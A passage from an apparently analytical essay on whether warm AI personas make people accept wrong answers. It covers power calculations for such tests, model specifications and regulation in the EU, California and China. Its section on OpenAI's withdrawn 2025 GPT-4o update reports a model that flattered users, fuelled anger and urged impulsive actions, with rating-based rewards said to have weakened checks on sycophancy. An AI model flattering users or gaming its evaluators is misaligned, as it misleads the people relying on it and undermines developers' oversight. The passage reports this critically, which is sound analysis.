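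Such a test needs more answers than most studies have collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a rise from 50% to 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 wrong answers for each version. To learn whether warmth affects wrong answers more than right ones, the developer has to compare two differences, which means estimating four rates instead of two. If the rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point gap between those differences takes about 780 answers in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 altogether.

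One person's responses are not independent, because some people accept almost everything. Suppose each person sees three wrong answers and the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2. The required number of responses then grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4, to about 540 per version, from 180 people. *The Decision to Verify* had about 100 people per version.

A developer who finds no significant difference between versions of a persona can't conclude that the warmer one is safe, since a small test would often miss a real effect. It is better to set a limit in advance, such as a five-percentage-point rise in how often people accept wrong answers, and release the persona only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the rise is below that limit. If warmth has no effect and people accept about half of the wrong answers, the developer would need about 1,570 independent wrong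 answers per version for an 80% chance of passing. Although this would be a large study for a university, it would be small for a company with millions of users.

Because both versions give the same answers, this test can't show whether warmth training has made the model itself less accurate. A second test should let each version answer freely, and some questions should have the user state a false belief or say they are sad. Companies that build companions by fine-tuning someone else's model should repeat both tests. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that safety checks still focus on the original model before release and can miss problems that customisation introduces.

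Volunteers in a test also know they are being studied, and they may care little about the questions. Developers could make the test more realistic by using volunteers' own tasks, but they could not ethically plant a false answer about someone's real medication. For high-stakes uses, it would be better to test professionals on invented cases and tell them afterwards which answers were wrong.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

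OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows why user ratings can't replace a test of this kind. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

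The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting its evaluators' quirks to look better without improving its responses. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training with each change removed individually, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

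Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. These are improvements, but testing whether a model flatters people doesn't measure whether they believe it.

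### What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec balances warmth against other aims by giving its rules different levels of authority. In the October 2025 version, being warm is a guideline, which a user can change just by writing in a different style. The rule against sycophancy is stronger, and only explicit instructions can override it. A rule at the highest level, which no user or business can override, forbids relationships that undermine people's capacity or desire for human ones. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own products will never override anything stronger than a guideline, so turning up ChatGPT's warmth should not make it sycophantic.

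OpenAI has revised the document since then. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. It has also kept adjusting ChatGPT's default manner. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". Any test of a persona can therefore go out of date quickly.

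*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec, which covers personality and style as well as safety. Such tests can show whether a model flatters a user, but not whether the user checks its answers.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants for its models, though some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but concedes that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. Like OpenAI's document, the constitution is better evidence of what a company intends than of how its models affect people.

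### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with overreliance most directly. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

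Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention a system's tone, but if a provider's own tests showed that a friendly persona made overseers miss more errors, the provider would struggle to argue that the design supported effective oversight. The Act separately bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, though ordinary friendliness would rarely meet that description.

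California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship with them, but not to those that only provide customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users known to be minors that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. These measures give adults no information about whether the chatbot's advice is sound.

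China has proposed regulating emotional design more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft barred providers from emotionally manipulating users and from designing services to replace human contact or create dependence. It also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A ban on manipulation covers more than a requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI, but it is harder to enforce because regulators have to decide when comfort becomes manipulation.

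### Free choice and undue influence

Adults have a strong claim to choose the manner of an assistant they use every day. People choose friendly doctors and blunt accountants without needing a regulator's permission, and OpenAI argues that no single default could suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in 2025. The measured harms of a warm tone are also modest and uncertain. It would be paternalistic to deprive a lonely person of a kind conversation because someone else might accept a wrong answer on a trivial subject.

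The case for protecting users is that people can't freely accept an influence they don't know about. Few users could say whether a friendly tone makes them check an AI's answers less. Companies also profit when people keep using a product, which gives them a reason to encourage attachment whether or not it helps the user. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, so continued use is weak evidence that a persona is good for someone.

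Much of this disagreement depends on what people would choose if they knew the effects. A company that had tested its persona could show the results beside the warmth setting, for instance that people accepted 60 of every 100 wrong answers from the warmer version and 50 from the plainer one. Some users would still choose the warmer version, and it would be hard to call that choice uninformed. Showing the results is a much weaker solution for children or people in acute crisis, who may be unable to weigh such a warning.

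A user's preference for a warm persona also justifies less when other people bear the risk. A nurse may enjoy a cheerful dosing assistant, but her patients haven't agreed to the risk that it will lead her to miss errors. Her hospital has good reason to set the assistant's tone, just as it sets the procedure for checking doses, even if she talks to whatever persona she likes at home.
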